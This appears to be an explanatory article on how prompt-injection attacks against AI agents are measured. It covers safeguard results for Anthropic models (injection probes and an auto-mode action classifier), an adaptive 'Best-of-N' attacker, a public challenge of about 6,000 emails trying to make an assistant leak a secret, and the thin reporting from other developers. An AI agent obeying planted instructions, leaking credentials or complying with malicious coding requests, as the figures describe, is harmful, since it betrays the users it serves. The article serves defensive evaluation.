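Anthropic's products put two further defences around the model. Prompt injection probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and flag text that looks like planted instructions. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that can block a dangerous action before the agent carries it out. The effects differ widely:

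| Model and task | Safeguard | Attempts that succeeded, without and with | Scenarios broken, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | Probes | 7.03% and 2.09% | 23 and 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding (July) | Probes | 0.56% and 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Probes | 9.26% and 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, screen | Probes | 7.14% and 5.11% | 7 and 8 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, browsing | Auto mode | 31.5% and 0.08% | 81 and 1 of 129 |
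| Opus 5, browsing | Auto mode | 3.70% and 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |

On coding tasks, the probes cut the success rate per attempt to between a fifth and a third of its level without them, but an attacker with 200 attempts still broke 18 of 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1. The probes mainly lower p, so an attacker can offset part of their effect by making more attempts. On screen tasks, the probes made little difference to Opus 4.8, and the number of broken scenarios rose by one, which is well within chance.

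Auto mode did far better, but it faced only ten attempts per scenario. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, a result compatible with up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios being broken within ten attempts. The test didn't measure what an adaptive attacker could achieve with 200 attempts.

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently, because one checks incoming text and the other checks outgoing actions. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their misses were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. But if the injections that fool one layer also tend to fool the other, as many as 10% could get past both. The results show that the combination works well on these attacks, but they don't show that the layers fail independently.

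These protections are part of the products, not the model. VentureBeat warns that a company building its own agent through Anthropic's API gets the model without them, so the rates without safeguards are the ones relevant to that company unless it adds its own.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic also tested its browser extension with what it calls a "Best-of-N" attacker. Despite the name, this program combines injection techniques already known to work and adapts to the model. Improved safeguards cut its success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, but the percentages are shares of the individual injections the agent encountered. A rate of 1.4% averages more than one success per 100 injections, so it could mean that many injections succeeded in a few environments or that one succeeded in each of many environments.

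### 6,000 emails to one assistant

A public challenge described in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) gave a much more reassuring result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and make it leak a secret, and about 6,000 attempts failed. The assistant operated under written rules against revealing credentials or running code in response to an email, so the challenge tested the model and those rules together.

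If every email had the same independent chance of success, 6,000 failures would put that chance below about 0.05%. But the emails varied in quality, and Willison warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. Shade succeeded in most of the screen scenarios against this same model with 200 attempts at each. A count of failed attempts is hard to interpret unless we know who made them and what the agent was doing.

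During the challenge, Google also suspended an account because of the number of incoming emails. A limit like this would interrupt a long attack, but it can also cut an assistant's owner off from legitimate mail.

### Scores without a number of attempts

Most published scores from other developers do not show how attack success grows with the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents available in May 2026 and found that OpenAI reported one robustness score for GPT-5.5, against known attacks on its connections to outside services. The score was 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Google published no success rate for Gemini 3. Meta reported that its protective software cut the attack success rate on a public set of 97 tasks from 17.6% to 1.75%, but did not break the results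 down by number of attempts.

Anthropic's reporting has the same gap for harmful requests that come from the user rather than from planted text. The company sent Opus 5 each of 61 malicious coding requests ten times and reports that the model refused 89% of the time. The other 11%, about 67 replies, could all come from seven requests, or the model could have complied at least once with every one of the 61.
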